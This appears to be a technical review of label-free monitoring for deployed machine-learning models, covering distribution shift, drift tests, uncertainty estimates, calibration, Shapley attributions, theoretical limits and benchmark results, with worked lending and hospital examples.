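# Monitoring deployed machine-learning models with uncertainty estimates and explanations: the evidence that it works

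## Why models are monitored without labels, and with which signals

Model monitoring means checking whether a machine-learning model's predictions remain good enough to use after its release. Before release, developers test the model on examples with known correct answers, or labels, and measure its accuracy, the share of predictions that match the labels. After release, most new inputs have no labels, so operators have to judge the model by other signals. Researchers have studied two of these extensively. Uncertainty estimates are numbers that should rise when a prediction is more likely to be wrong, and attributions assign each input feature a share of the prediction.

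Monitoring practice is less settled than the size of the literature suggests. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry works in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, still quoted practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on methods.

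### A lender that waits for its answers

Suppose a lender uses a model to predict whether applicants will repay a one-year loan. When the lender approves an application in March, it has to wait until the following March to know for certain whether the borrower repaid. If the model's accuracy fell this spring, the lender won't have complete figures showing the drop until next spring, after another year of lending. Partial figures are available sooner, but they are misleading because a borrower can default in the third month, while full repayment is confirmed only at the end of the loan.

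Some labels never arrive, which is a worse problem than delay. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, points out that the lender learns the outcome only for people who received a loan. The repayment records therefore do not show when the model wrongly refused good applicants.

A hospital gets its labels sooner but also has less time to act. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, worked with a model that predicts whether a patient in general internal medicine will die within 14 days. The label can take up to two weeks to arrive, and doctors make their decisions during that time.

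The delay before labels arrive varies widely by industry. Internet advertising gets them almost at once. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the gap between decision and label the "blind period", and puts it at days or weeks for card fraud and months to years for insurance claims. Labels can also be expensive to produce. *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medical images, where labelling even a small sample takes hours of expert work and the experts may disagree.

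### Two meanings of failure, two sorts of shift

"Failure" can mean a single wrong prediction or a fall in accuracy over a period. A model that handles 1,000 applications a month with a steady 90% accuracy makes about 100 wrong predictions every month. If its accuracy drops to 85%, it makes about 150, but no single error proves that anything has changed. An operator who suspects a wrong prediction can pass that case to a person, whereas a fall in accuracy calls for retraining or withdrawing the model.

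Accuracy usually falls because the world has moved away from the training data. Write P(x) for the distribution of the inputs and P(y|x) for the probability of each answer given an input. Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays as it was. Mougan Navarro imagines a model that detects COVID-19 from the sound of a cough. Its developers recorded the training coughs in quiet hospital rooms, and its users then cough into their phones, with background noise and recordings that start halfway through. Concept shift is a change in P(y|x): a flat in the city centre loses value during the pandemic although nothing about the flat is different. For the lender, an advertising campaign that brings in younger applicants is a covariate shift, and a recession in which people with the same income and debts default more often is a concept shift. (The vocabulary is untidy. Many papers write "data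 drift" for covariate shift, and some use "concept drift" for any change over time. There is also "label shift", a change in how common each answer is.)

Under a pure covariate shift, old labels can still be used to estimate a model's accuracy. Suppose a lender's model was right for 80% of past applicants under 30, who made up a fifth of the total, and for 90% of the rest. Its overall accuracy was 88%. If applicants under 30 now make up two fifths, the lender can reweight the old cases to match and expect 86% accuracy, without new labels. This method, called *importance weighting*, depends on the accuracy within each age group staying the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes that dependence as common to methods that estimate performance without labels, since they assume that P(y|x) has not changed.

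A change in the inputs does not always harm a model's performance. If a feature is random noise that the model has learned to ignore, its distribution can change by any amount without affecting the predictions. Harmless shifts also occur in real records. When Nguyen and colleagues trained their hospital model on data from before 2018 and tested it on the following years in half-year slices, its performance hardly dropped. Performance fell clearly when they trained it on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures with more and more patients from outside that range. A useful monitor would raise an alarm over the older patients but not over the hospital's later years.

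### The usual baselines, and their needless alarms

Most operators begin by comparing new inputs with old ones. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for one numerical feature at a time. For income, for example, it compares the share of people below each income level in the two datasets, and its statistic D is the largest gap. If 40% of past applicants earned under €30,000 and 52% of this month's applicants do, and the gap is no larger at any other income level, then D is 0.12. The test converts D into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both datasets came from the same population, and a small p-value triggers an alarm.

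With large samples, even trivial shifts trigger alarms. For two sets of n people each, the usual 5% threshold for D is about 1.36 × √(2/n), which is 0.06 for 1,000 people and 0.006 for 100,000. A large lender therefore gets an alarm over a gap of 0.6 percentage points, far too small to noticeably affect most models' performance. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and Yang, 2025), a paper from American Express, describes controlling false positives on very large datasets as extremely challenging when labels are not promptly available. Monitoring many features also makes false alarms more likely. Twenty unrelated features, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, give a 64% chance of at least one. Klaise and colleagues mention the standard correction, which requires stronger evidence from each feature, but it only removes alarms that arise by chance, so real but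 harmless shifts can still trigger alarms.

The Population Stability Index (PSI) is the habit of the credit industry. The analyst sorts a feature into B groups, finds the share of people in each group in the old data (pᵢ) and the new (qᵢ), and adds up:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{B} (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

If three income bands held 50%, 30% and 20% of applicants and now hold 40%, 30% and 30%, the index is 0.022 + 0 + 0.041, or about 0.06. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) sets out the conventional reading, in which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value above 0.25 means a substantial one. Solozobov gives 0.2 as the typical alarm level in financial services.

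These cut-offs don't depend on the number of people or groups used to calculate the index. Even when the population hasn't changed, the index averages roughly (B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m) for B groups and samples of n and m people. With ten groups and 100 people in each sample, that is 0.18, which is close to the alarm cut-off. With very large samples, the 0.06 above would reflect a real change, but the cut-offs would not flag it.

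A deeper fault of both baselines is that their calculations don't involve the model. Mougan and Nielsen (2022) demonstrated this on house prices in *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap*. They shifted the living area, the basement area and a column of random noise by five standard deviations each, and both baselines flagged all three. An operator who sees only these tests cannot tell that the shift in the noise column is irrelevant to predicting prices. Solozobov warns that such alarms lead to needless retraining and to staff who stop believing the alarms. Feature-by-feature tests can also miss a shift. If incomes and debts each keep their old distribution but the heavy debts now belong to the people with low incomes, neither test detects the change.

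### Uncertainty estimates

Uncertainty estimates depend on the model itself. A classifier normally outputs a probability for each possible answer. The simplest uncertainty estimate uses the largest of these probabilities, called the top-class confidence, and treats low confidence as high uncertainty.

Entropy uses all the predicted probabilities and is calculated as −Σ p ln p. Suppose the lender's model chooses between "repays on time", "repays late" and "defaults". The outputs (0.70, 0.30, 0) and (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) have the same top-class confidence, but their entropies are 0.61 and 0.82, because the second output spreads the remaining probability over more answers. With only two possible answers, entropy and confidence rank all cases in the same order of uncertainty.

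Both numbers come from a single model. An ensemble is several models trained for the same task, often with the same design but different random starting values, and the disagreement among them serves as the uncertainty estimate. Suppose five models all give applicant A a 50% chance of default, but give applicant B 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average is 50% for both applicants, but only B's predictions disagree. The agreement on A suggests that the recorded features aren't enough to predict whether A will repay. The disagreement on B suggests that the training data included few people like B, so each model generalized differently. Cases like B are the most important to detect in monitoring, because unfamiliar inputs should produce this kind of disagreement.

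Training five models takes five times as much computation as training one. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with only one trained model. *Dropout* switches off a random part of a neural network at each training step to keep the network from relying on any one unit. Engineers normally disable it once training ends. If they leave it on and run the same input through the network fifty times, they get fifty slightly different answers, and they can use the spread of these answers in place of the ensemble's disagreement.

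For a model that predicts a quantity, such as a house price, uncertainty is naturally expressed as a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. A wide interval signals high uncertainty. Mougan and Nielsen build their intervals with the bootstrap, which draws new training sets from the old one with replacement and refits the model on each. They combine the spread of the refitted models' predictions for a new house with the size of the models' errors on known houses. Errors on houses left out of a refit get the most weight (a bootstrap sample contains on average 63.2% of the original rows). Only the spread depends on the particular house, so if the interval widens for an unusual house, it is entirely because the refitted models disagree more about it.

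Intervals are judged by their coverage, the share of true values that fall inside them. These intervals were tested on eight public datasets, with stated probabilities from 75% to 99%. For decision trees, their coverage differed from the stated probability by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with about 21 for the older bootstrap method they extend. The test data were a random tenth of each dataset, so the results measure accuracy only when the data have not shifted.

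### Calibration

Coverage is a special case of calibration. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its observed accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Klaise and colleagues report that models are typically not well calibrated, which can lead to overconfident predictions on inputs unlike the training data.

If a model is calibrated, its confidence can be used to estimate its accuracy without labels. For example, if it makes 500 predictions at 90% confidence and 500 at 70%, we should expect 450 + 350 = 800 correct answers, an accuracy of 80%. NannyML, an open-source monitoring library, has a method based on this idea. Solozobov objects that the method is circular because concept shift also damages the calibration, which typically makes the estimate too high just when the operator needs it.

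Estimating a model's accuracy over a period requires calibrated confidence, but catching individual wrong predictions requires confidence that is lower for predictions more likely to be wrong. If 5% of a ward's patients die, a model that gives every patient a 5% risk of death is perfectly calibrated. It predicts that everyone survives, with 95% confidence, and is right 95% of the time. But its confidence never varies, so it doesn't show which predictions are wrong. Conversely, a model may report 99% confidence for predictions that are right 85% of the time and 90% for predictions that are right 60% of the time. An operator can still use those inflated numbers to pick out the doubtful cases.

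### Attributions

An attribution addresses a different matter, namely how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The method in most of the monitoring literature is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. SHAP is the common software for it. The features are the players, N is the set of all p features, and val(T) is the value of a subset T: the model's expected prediction when only the features in T are known, minus its average prediction. The share of feature j is

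$$S_j = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(p-|T|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl(\text{val}(T \cup \{j\}) - \text{val}(T)\bigr)$$

The Shapley value of feature j is the average change in the expected prediction when j is revealed, taken over every order in which the features can be revealed one at a time.

With two features the sum is short enough to do by hand. Let the lender's risk score be 20 + 0.5 × debt − 1 × years, where debt is a percentage of income and years is time in the current job. The average applicant has a debt of 30 and 6 years, and so a score of 29. An applicant with a debt of 50 and 2 years scores 43, which is 14 above average. If only the debt is known, the expected score is 39, so val(debt) = 10. If only the years are known it is 33, so val(years) = 4. Both together give 14. There are two orders, each with weight ½:

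- debt: ½ × (10 − 0) + ½ × (14 − 4) = 10
- years: ½ × (4 − 0) + ½ × (14 − 10) = 4

The shares add up to the 14 points, as Shapley values always do. For a linear model with independent features, Mougan Navarro also gives a shortcut in which each share is the coefficient times the feature's value minus its mean. Here the shares are 0.5 × (50 − 30) = 10 and −1 × (2 − 6) = 4.

The long formula is useful when features interact. Suppose the model adds 6 more points because heavy debt and a new job are worse together than apart, and these points appear only once both facts are known. Then val of the pair is 20, and the same arithmetic gives debt 13 and years 7, with the 6 extra points split evenly between them.

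Attributions are useful for monitoring because a feature that doesn't influence the prediction gets a share of zero, however far its values move. The noise column that set off both baselines would not change the attributions. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) bases a monitor on this property, comparing the distribution of attributions on new data with the distribution on reference data. However, the zero is guaranteed only if the software fills in the unknown features with values drawn from the whole population. If it draws them from people who resemble the applicant in the known features, an unused feature may get credit because it correlates with a used one.

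Attributions can also be computed for the *loss*, the size of the model's error, instead of the *prediction*. Two applicants with the same debt of 50 and the same 2 years in the job get identical scores and identical attributions, +10 for debt and +4 for time in the job. If one defaults and the other repays, the ten points from debt reduced the error for the defaulter, by moving the score in the right direction, and increased it for the other applicant. Loss attributions can therefore show which feature is increasing the error, and Mougan and Nielsen mention an earlier proposal to track them over time to find bugs in the data pipeline. But computing them requires the label, which the lender only gets after a year.

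### How to score a monitor

Researchers evaluate a monitor on labelled data, hiding the labels from the monitor and then using them to check its flags. The detection rate is the share of failures that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-failures that it flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 predictions are wrong, and a monitor flags 40 of these along with 95 of the 950 correct ones. Its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 10%, but staff who check all 135 flagged predictions will find nothing wrong with about 70% of them.

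Both rates depend on where the operator sets the threshold, but the area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Mougan and colleagues use AUC to measure how much has changed, not how good the monitor is. They train a classifier to tell new attributions from old ones and report the classifier's AUC, where 0.5 means that the two sets look alike.

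When a monitor outputs an accuracy estimate, its score is the absolute difference between that estimate and the model's true accuracy. An estimate of 88% when the true accuracy is 82% is off by 6 percentage points.

A monitor meant to detect falls in accuracy can raise false alarms on data that have not changed and on data that have shifted without reducing accuracy. A designer can fix the first rate in advance by running the monitor on unshifted data and setting the threshold so that, say, one check in ten exceeds it, as Nguyen and colleagues did in their benchmark comparisons. At that rate, a weekly check raises about five false alarms a year on unchanged data. Setting the threshold this way does not control how often the monitor reacts to harmless shifts, which the designer can measure only by testing the monitor on such shifts.

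Such tests have few cases to work with, because five years of monthly reviews contain thousands of predictions but only 60 months, and perhaps two or three real falls in performance. Researchers therefore draw many small samples from one dataset that they know to be harmful. Nguyen and colleagues used samples of 10, 20 and 50 inputs. A 90% detection rate in such an experiment means that the monitor caught nine in ten samples of the same shift, which is a much weaker result than catching nine in ten different shifts.

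## Theory: what the two signals can reveal without labels

### When mean confidence equals accuracy

Estimating accuracy from confidence works if the model is still calibrated on the new data. Let A equal 1 when a prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let c(x) be the model's confidence on input x. Calibration on the new data means that E[A | c(x) = c] = c for every confidence level c. Averaging over the new inputs gives

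$$\text{accuracy} = E[A] = E\bigl[\,E[A \mid c(x)]\,\bigr] = E[c(x)]$$

The last term is the mean confidence.

Suppose the lender's model makes 600 predictions with confidence 0.95 and 400 with confidence 0.60. If the model is calibrated, we expect 570 + 240 = 810 to be correct, so the estimated accuracy is 81%. Chance typically moves the true accuracy by about one percentage point. Now suppose a recession hits the applicants the model is most confident about, and only 70% of the 600 predictions at 0.95 are correct. The model then gets 420 + 240 = 660 right, an accuracy of 66%, but the estimate stays at 81% because the model still outputs 0.95 for those 600 people.

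The equation can hold without perfect calibration at every level, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the 600 predictions are right 93% of the time and the 400 are right 63%, the total number correct is 558 + 252, which is again 810.

Some methods use disagreement between models instead of confidence, and they depend on a similar condition. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes one that trains two models on the same data with different randomization and estimates the error rate as the share of new inputs on which they disagree. This estimate can be accurate. For example, if 80% of such models predict repayment for each applicant in a group, and 80% of the group repays, a randomly chosen model is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and two randomly chosen models disagree with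 the same probability. If only 60% of the group repays, the error rises to 0.44 but the disagreement stays at 0.32.

Concept shift can break calibration, and so can covariate shift alone. Suppose that half the applicants whose predictions have 80% confidence own their home and half rent, and that the model is right about 90% of the owners and 70% of the renters. The model is calibrated at that level because its average accuracy is 80%. If an advertising campaign then brings in only renters, accuracy at that level drops to 70%, even though owners and renters behave as before. Calibration survives every covariate shift only if confidence matches accuracy for each kind of input, which the usual calibration tests don't check. Garg and colleagues note that deep networks calibrated on their training distribution are generally not calibrated on a new one.

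### Why pure concept shift is invisible

Uncertainty estimates and attributions are both calculated from the model and its inputs, so without labels they cannot detect a concept shift that changes P(y|x) but leaves the input distribution P(x) unchanged. Let M be any number that a label-free monitor computes from the model, the new inputs and data stored before the shift, such as a mean confidence, an ensemble's disagreement, a distance between two sets of Shapley values, or some combination of these. The distribution of M depends only on the model, the stored data and P(x). The shift changes none of these, so M has exactly the same distribution after the shift as before it.

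The monitor therefore raises an alarm equally often with or without the shift, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. If the operator has set the threshold so that one check in ten gives a false alarm, one check in ten will give an alarm after the shift, however bad the shift is. More data or a better ensemble won't help. The argument doesn't apply to loss attributions, but only because they use labels.

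There is also no limit on how far performance can fall while the inputs look the same. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, point out that the natural estimate in this case is that performance hasn't changed, even though the labels could be anything. If every applicant who would have repaid now defaults, and every applicant who would have defaulted now repays, a model's accuracy drops from 90% to 10% while its confidence scores stay the same.

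Solozobov illustrated this limit using artificial shifts and about 590,000 transactions from the IEEE-CIS fraud dataset. His combination of label-free indicators detected covariate shifts, and mixtures of covariate and concept shift, in every monitoring window, but it did not detect concept shift when the inputs were unchanged. The argument above guarantees that failure, so it isn't independent evidence. He argues that the case still matters because fraudsters have a motive to change their methods while keeping their transactions looking like everyone else's.

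Most concept shifts outside fraud probably change the inputs too. A recession, for example, changes both incomes and how often people with a given income default. A label-free monitor may then raise an alarm, but only because incomes changed. If incomes barely move while default rates double, the alarm will be weak or absent.

One published example seems to contradict this, but it uses labels from after the shift. In an earlier workshop version of their paper on explanation shift, Mougan and colleagues kept the inputs fixed, swapped the effects of two features on the target, and showed that the attributions changed. They compared a model trained on the old targets with one trained on the new targets, which would not be available in label-free monitoring. In the later version, they concede that the method cannot detect concept shift.

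### The general impossibility result

Garg and colleagues proved a broader result that also covers shifts in which the inputs change. They assume the operator knows the exact joint distribution of the old inputs and labels, and the exact distribution of the new inputs. Without assumptions about the classifier, the operator can determine its accuracy on the new data only if these distributions leave exactly one possible P(y|x) for that data.

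The proof constructs a classifier whose error rate can't be determined from the unlabelled data. Suppose half of the new applicants are under 30, and the lender can't rule out either of two worlds. In world A, 40% of the young and 10% of the older applicants default. In world B, 20% of the young and 30% of the older ones do. For each group, the classifier predicts the outcome that is more likely in world B than in world A: repayment for the young and default for the older. Its error is (40 + 90) / 2 = 65% in world A and (20 + 70) / 2 = 45% in world B. The unlabelled data are identical in both worlds, so no method can return the correct error rate for both.

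That classifier is unrealistic, which limits what the theorem establishes. A model that predicts repayment for everyone has an error of 25% in either world, so its accuracy is known even though P(y|x) is not. The theorem rules out a method that works for every classifier and every shift. A method may still work well for the classifiers and shifts found in practice, but only experiments can show whether it does.

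### Assumptions that restore an answer

Covariate shift is one sufficient assumption, because it justifies importance weighting, but Garg and colleagues add that every kind of input in the new data must also occur in the old. For example, a hospital with no records of patients over 52 has no cases to reweight for a patient of 80.

Under label shift, the proportions of the answers change, but the inputs that go with each answer keep their distribution, so P(x|y) stays fixed. Defaulters may become more common, for example, but look the same as before. The new proportions can then be worked out from the inputs alone, provided the distributions for the different answers are distinct enough (formally, linearly independent).

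These two assumptions can give opposite verdicts on the same data. Take a simple model that predicts late payment whenever an applicant's file shows an earlier late payment. Among 1,000 past borrowers the counts were:

| | Paid late | Paid on time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier late payment on file | 320 | 180 |
| None on file | 80 | 420 |

The model was wrong about 180 + 80 = 260 borrowers, an accuracy of 74%. Among the next 1,000 borrowers, the share who had paid late before rose from 50% to 60%.

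- Under covariate shift, the model is still wrong about 36% of those with a late payment on file and 16% of the others. That makes 216 + 64 = 280 errors, and accuracy *falls* to 72%.
- Under label shift, 80% of late payers and 30% of punctual ones still have an earlier late payment on file. A share of 60% then implies that 600 of the 1,000 will pay late. The model misses 20% of these and wrongly flags 30% of the other 400, which makes 240 errors, and accuracy *rises* to 76%.

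Garg and colleagues make the same point with two overlapping normal distributions. They state that the two estimates differ for every classifier, but their proof contains a sign error. The differences can cancel, so the estimates coincide for some classifiers. The conclusion still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which they differ. Unlabelled data can occasionally exclude label shift. If 90% of the new applicants had an earlier late payment on file, for example, no mixture of late and punctual payers would produce that share. But unlabelled data can never confirm covariate shift, because that is a claim about labels nobody has seen.

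Chen and colleagues propose a weaker assumption, *sparse joint shift*, under which the labels and a few features may change together. Their example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. Two years after its release, departures have risen in some states and fallen in others, but within each state the customers who leave still resemble those who left before. This is neither a covariate shift nor a label shift. Chen and colleagues prove that the new joint distribution is still recoverable if the features that didn't shift differ enough between customers who leave and customers who stay. The operator doesn't have to know which features shifted, but does have to know that only a few did, because the condition cannot hold in general once more than half of the features may shift.

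Each of these assumptions rules out pure concept shift rather than making it detectable, because each implies that if the inputs haven't changed, nothing has. Pure concept shift is the dangerous case, so an operator who adopts one of these assumptions has to defend it with knowledge of the business or the hospital ward.

### What a change in attributions implies

Mougan and colleagues claim only that attributions track changes in how the model behaves, not that they estimate its accuracy. Their central proposition is that two inputs with different predictions must have different Shapley values. An input's Shapley values add up to its prediction minus the average prediction, so if two predictions differ, at least one Shapley value must differ too. The same reasoning applies to whole datasets. If the distribution of predictions changes, so does the joint distribution of the attributions.

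The proposition holds only if the average prediction is a fixed number. In the lender's earlier risk score, each point of debt added 0.5. If every applicant's debt rises by 20 points, every score rises by 10. Software that keeps the old average adds 10 to each applicant's attribution for debt. Software that recomputes the average from the new data returns the same attributions as before, so they don't show the shift.

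The converse of the proposition is false, and Mougan and colleagues give a counterexample. A model adds two independent features, f(x) = x₁ + x₂. In the old data x₁ is uniform between 0 and 1 and x₂ is uniform between 1 and 2, and in the new data the ranges are swapped. The sum has the same distribution either way, so a monitor that tests only the predictions doesn't detect the change. (The paper describes that distribution as uniform between 0 and 3. It is actually triangular between 1 and 3, with its peak at 2, but the error doesn't affect the argument.) Each feature's attribution is its value minus its old average, which was 0.5 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂. In the old data both attributions lie between −0.5 and 0.5. In the new data that of x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and that of x₂ between −1.5 and −0.5, so neither overlaps its old range.

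Whether this favours attributions depends on the monitor's purpose. If the target is the sum of the two features, the model is as accurate after the exchange as before, and an alarm would be a false one. If the true relation departs from that sum outside the ranges in the training data, the attributions are the same, but the model is now extrapolating and the alarm is useful.

A more direct argument for monitoring attributions is that a feature the model doesn't use gets an attribution of zero. Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with a linear regression whose target doesn't depend on the third feature, x₃. But a regression fitted to a finite sample almost never gives such a feature a coefficient of exactly zero. If the coefficient is 0.001, the attribution is 0.001 × (x₃ − mean), a rescaled copy of the feature. Rescaling doesn't change the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, so the test raises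 the same needless alarm for the attribution as for the raw feature. To avoid this, the designer has to use a model that drops useless features completely or a test that takes the size of the attributions into account.

When the model and attribution method are fixed, attributions are functions of the inputs, so their distribution can change only if the input distribution does. A change in the distribution of predictions implies a change in attributions, and a change in attributions implies a change in inputs, but the reverse does not hold in either case. Attributions therefore contain no information about a shift that the raw inputs lack. Any advantage must come from filtering, which shrinks changes irrelevant to the model and makes relevant ones stand out. Mougan and colleagues presented explanation shift as a better indicator of falling predictive performance in the workshop version of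 their paper, but they write in the later version that the method cannot predict such a fall.

### The example of correlated inputs

Mougan and colleagues also argue that attributions reveal changes in how features relate to each other that tests of individual features miss, such as heavy debts moving to people with low incomes. In their linear example, f(x) = γ + a·x₁ + b·x₂, the features are normal with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. They are independent in the old data and have correlation ρ in the new data. The distribution of each feature stays the same, but Mougan and colleagues claim that the distribution of each attribution changes.

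In the workshop version's appendix, the derivation computes the new attributions by conditioning on the *new* correlation. Several of the printed equations contain slips, but carried through correctly the method gives

$$S_1 = a(x_1-\mu_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\left[\,b\,\tfrac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}(x_1-\mu_1) - a\,\tfrac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}(x_2-\mu_2)\right]$$

With a = b = 1, standard deviations of 1 and ρ = 0.6, an applicant two units above average on x₁ and average on x₂ gets shares of 2.6 and −0.6. Before the shift, an identical applicant got 2 and 0. The model and the applicant are the same in both calculations, so the bracketed term comes entirely from the change in the reference population.

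If a monitor keeps the attribution method fitted to the old data, ρ = 0 in the formula and the share of x₁ is a(x₁ − μ₁). The distributions of this share and of x₂'s share are then the same before and after the shift, so testing the attributions one at a time misses the shift, just as testing the inputs one at a time does. The example holds only if the attributions are recomputed with the new data's correlations.

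A joint test of the two attributions could still find the new correlation, but the detector that Mougan and colleagues use could not. It is a linear classifier, and because the old and new attributions are symmetric around the same centre, every linear score has an AUC of exactly 0.5. A plain test of the predictions would do better, because their variance rises from 2 to 3.2 with the numbers above.

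When the model contains an interaction, a change in the correlation between features can change the average attributions. Suppose f(x) = x₁·x₂, both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation changes from 0 to ρ. Each fixed attribution is half the product, so its average moves from 0 to ρ/2. The average prediction also moves, from 0 to ρ, so for this kind of shift the case for attributions over predictions has to come from experiments.

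### What the guarantees for disagreement assume

Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for D3M, a monitor that compares the deployed model with alternatives that fit the old data about as well. It raises an alarm when the alternatives disagree with the deployed model more on new inputs than on old ones. Unlike importance weighting, this doesn't require the new inputs to resemble old ones. Models that agree about patients under 52 may well disagree about patients of 80, which indicates that the old data don't determine which predictions are right for the older patients.

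The proofs cover binary classification on batches of independent inputs. They also assume that a single rule determines the correct answer for every input, that this rule belongs to the class of models the monitor searches, and that it stays the same after deployment, which excludes concept shift. Such a rule is unlikely to exist in medicine, where two patients with identical records can have different outcomes.

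Given these assumptions, a fall in accuracy produces disagreement. The correct rule fits the old data perfectly, so it is one of the alternative models. It disagrees with the deployed model exactly where the deployed model is wrong, so their disagreement rises with the error rate.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that disagreement implies a fall in accuracy, but only under a condition that cannot be met. Let κ be the largest amount by which the shift may change the probability of any event (the total variation distance), and ε the error rate on the old data. The proof requires disagreement to grow by at least 2(κ + ε). But disagreement between two fixed models is an event, so its probability can grow by at most κ. The guarantees therefore concern *disagreement*, and they call a shift "non-deteriorating" if it adds none. If the deployed model is right about all the older patients while the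 models it is compared with are wrong, an alarm counts as correct although accuracy hasn't fallen. They acknowledge that for very flexible model classes most shifts count as deteriorating by this definition.

The bound on false alarms is

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,O\!\left(e^{\,d - n\varepsilon_0^2}\right)$$

where α is the chosen false-alarm rate, n the number of training examples, d the VC dimension (a measure of how flexible the model class is) and ε₀ a margin that cannot exceed the model's own error rate. For a model with 5% error and 10,000 training examples, nε₀² is at most 25. A linear classifier with 30 features has d = 31, so the exponent is positive and the bound is useless. With 100,000 examples nε₀² can reach 250 and the extra term is negligible. Neural networks usually have a far larger d than that.

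The monitor compares the largest disagreement on new inputs with the largest on old ones, so it can miss a harmful shift if a mediocre model allows a lot of disagreement on the old data. If the deployed model is wrong on 10% of the old data and a rival is wrong on a different 10%, they already disagree on 20%. Nguyen and colleagues prove that when the largest disagreement doesn't rise above its old level, the detection rate stays on the order of the false-alarm rate, no matter how many new inputs arrive. Their definitions also imply that any shift that more than doubles the error rate is detectable with enough data, because the old disagreement can't exceed twice the old error rate and the new disagreement is at least the new error rate. If the old error rate is 10%, a rise to 21% should therefore be detected, but a rise to 15% may be missed.

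These results all apply to an idealised algorithm that searches the whole model class for the rival that disagrees most. The working version instead draws models at random from an approximate distribution. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that some of these models may fit the old data worse than the theory allows, so the proofs don't automatically apply to the working version.

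## Benchmarks: finding single wrong predictions by their uncertainty

Labelled test data makes it easy to check whether a model's wrong predictions have higher uncertainty than its correct ones. Researchers usually report an AUC that measures how well low confidence separates wrong predictions from correct ones. There are no theoretical guarantees about this AUC for the models people use in practice, so the evidence has to come from benchmarks.

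### The softmax baseline

Most neural classifiers end in a *softmax*, which converts the network's raw score zᵢ for each possible answer into a probability, exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the largest of these probabilities to find errors. On unshifted test sets, the AUC was 0.97 for handwritten digits (MNIST), 0.93 for small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10), 0.87 for photographs in a hundred categories (CIFAR-100) and 0.82 for judging whether film reviews were favourable.

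The wrong predictions had high confidence, averaging 86% for the digits and 80% for CIFAR-10. They could be detected only because the right predictions had even higher confidence. The digit classifier also gave images of random noise an average confidence of 91%. Softmax confidence was therefore useful for ranking predictions but misleading as a probability.

Even so, many flags fall on correct predictions when errors are rare. The CIFAR-10 model was wrong on 5% of images, so about 5% of randomly flagged predictions would be wrong. With uncertainty-based flagging, which had an AUC of 0.93, about 43% of flagged predictions were wrong, averaged over the possible detection rates.

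### Calibration under graded corruption

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested how reliable uncertainty estimates remain when the data shift. They trained networks on clean images from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, then corrupted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. They also tested models that predict whether a user clicks on an online advertisement, using 37 million records from the company Criteo, and shifted these records by replacing a growing share of the categorical values with random ones.

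Their main measure of calibration was the *expected calibration error*. To calculate it, the analyst groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The table gives the median and upper quartile of this error over the corrupted versions of each dataset, in percentage points.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
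|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 / 28.8 | 10.2 / 16.4 | 9.7 / 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 / 18.0 | 7.2 / 12.9 | 11.3 / 14.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 / 17.4 | 4.3 / 10.9 | 8.5 / 11.6 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 / 11.0 | 3.2 / 5.3 | 10.0 / 14.1 |

*Temperature scaling* divides all the raw scores by one constant, chosen on held-out data from before the shift so that confidence matches accuracy. It worked well on clean and mildly corrupted images, but its calibration error grew sharply as the corruption increased. On the Criteo records, it left the model worse calibrated than no correction did.

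Ensembles held up best on the images, and five networks were enough to get most of their advantage. Doubling the width of a single network brought no improvement at medium or high corruption, so the benefit didn't come just from having more parameters. Every method still declined in both accuracy and the quality of its uncertainty estimates.

The order of the methods was mostly the same across datasets, with two exceptions. On shifted MNIST digits, the best method was stochastic variational inference, which learns a probability distribution for each weight, but Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to train on larger problems. On the Criteo records, ensembles were about as poorly calibrated as a single network, although they ranked clicks better at most levels of shift. A lender's data look more like Criteo's records than like photographs, so an ensemble's confidence may not stay calibrated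 on them.

### Abstaining on the least certain cases

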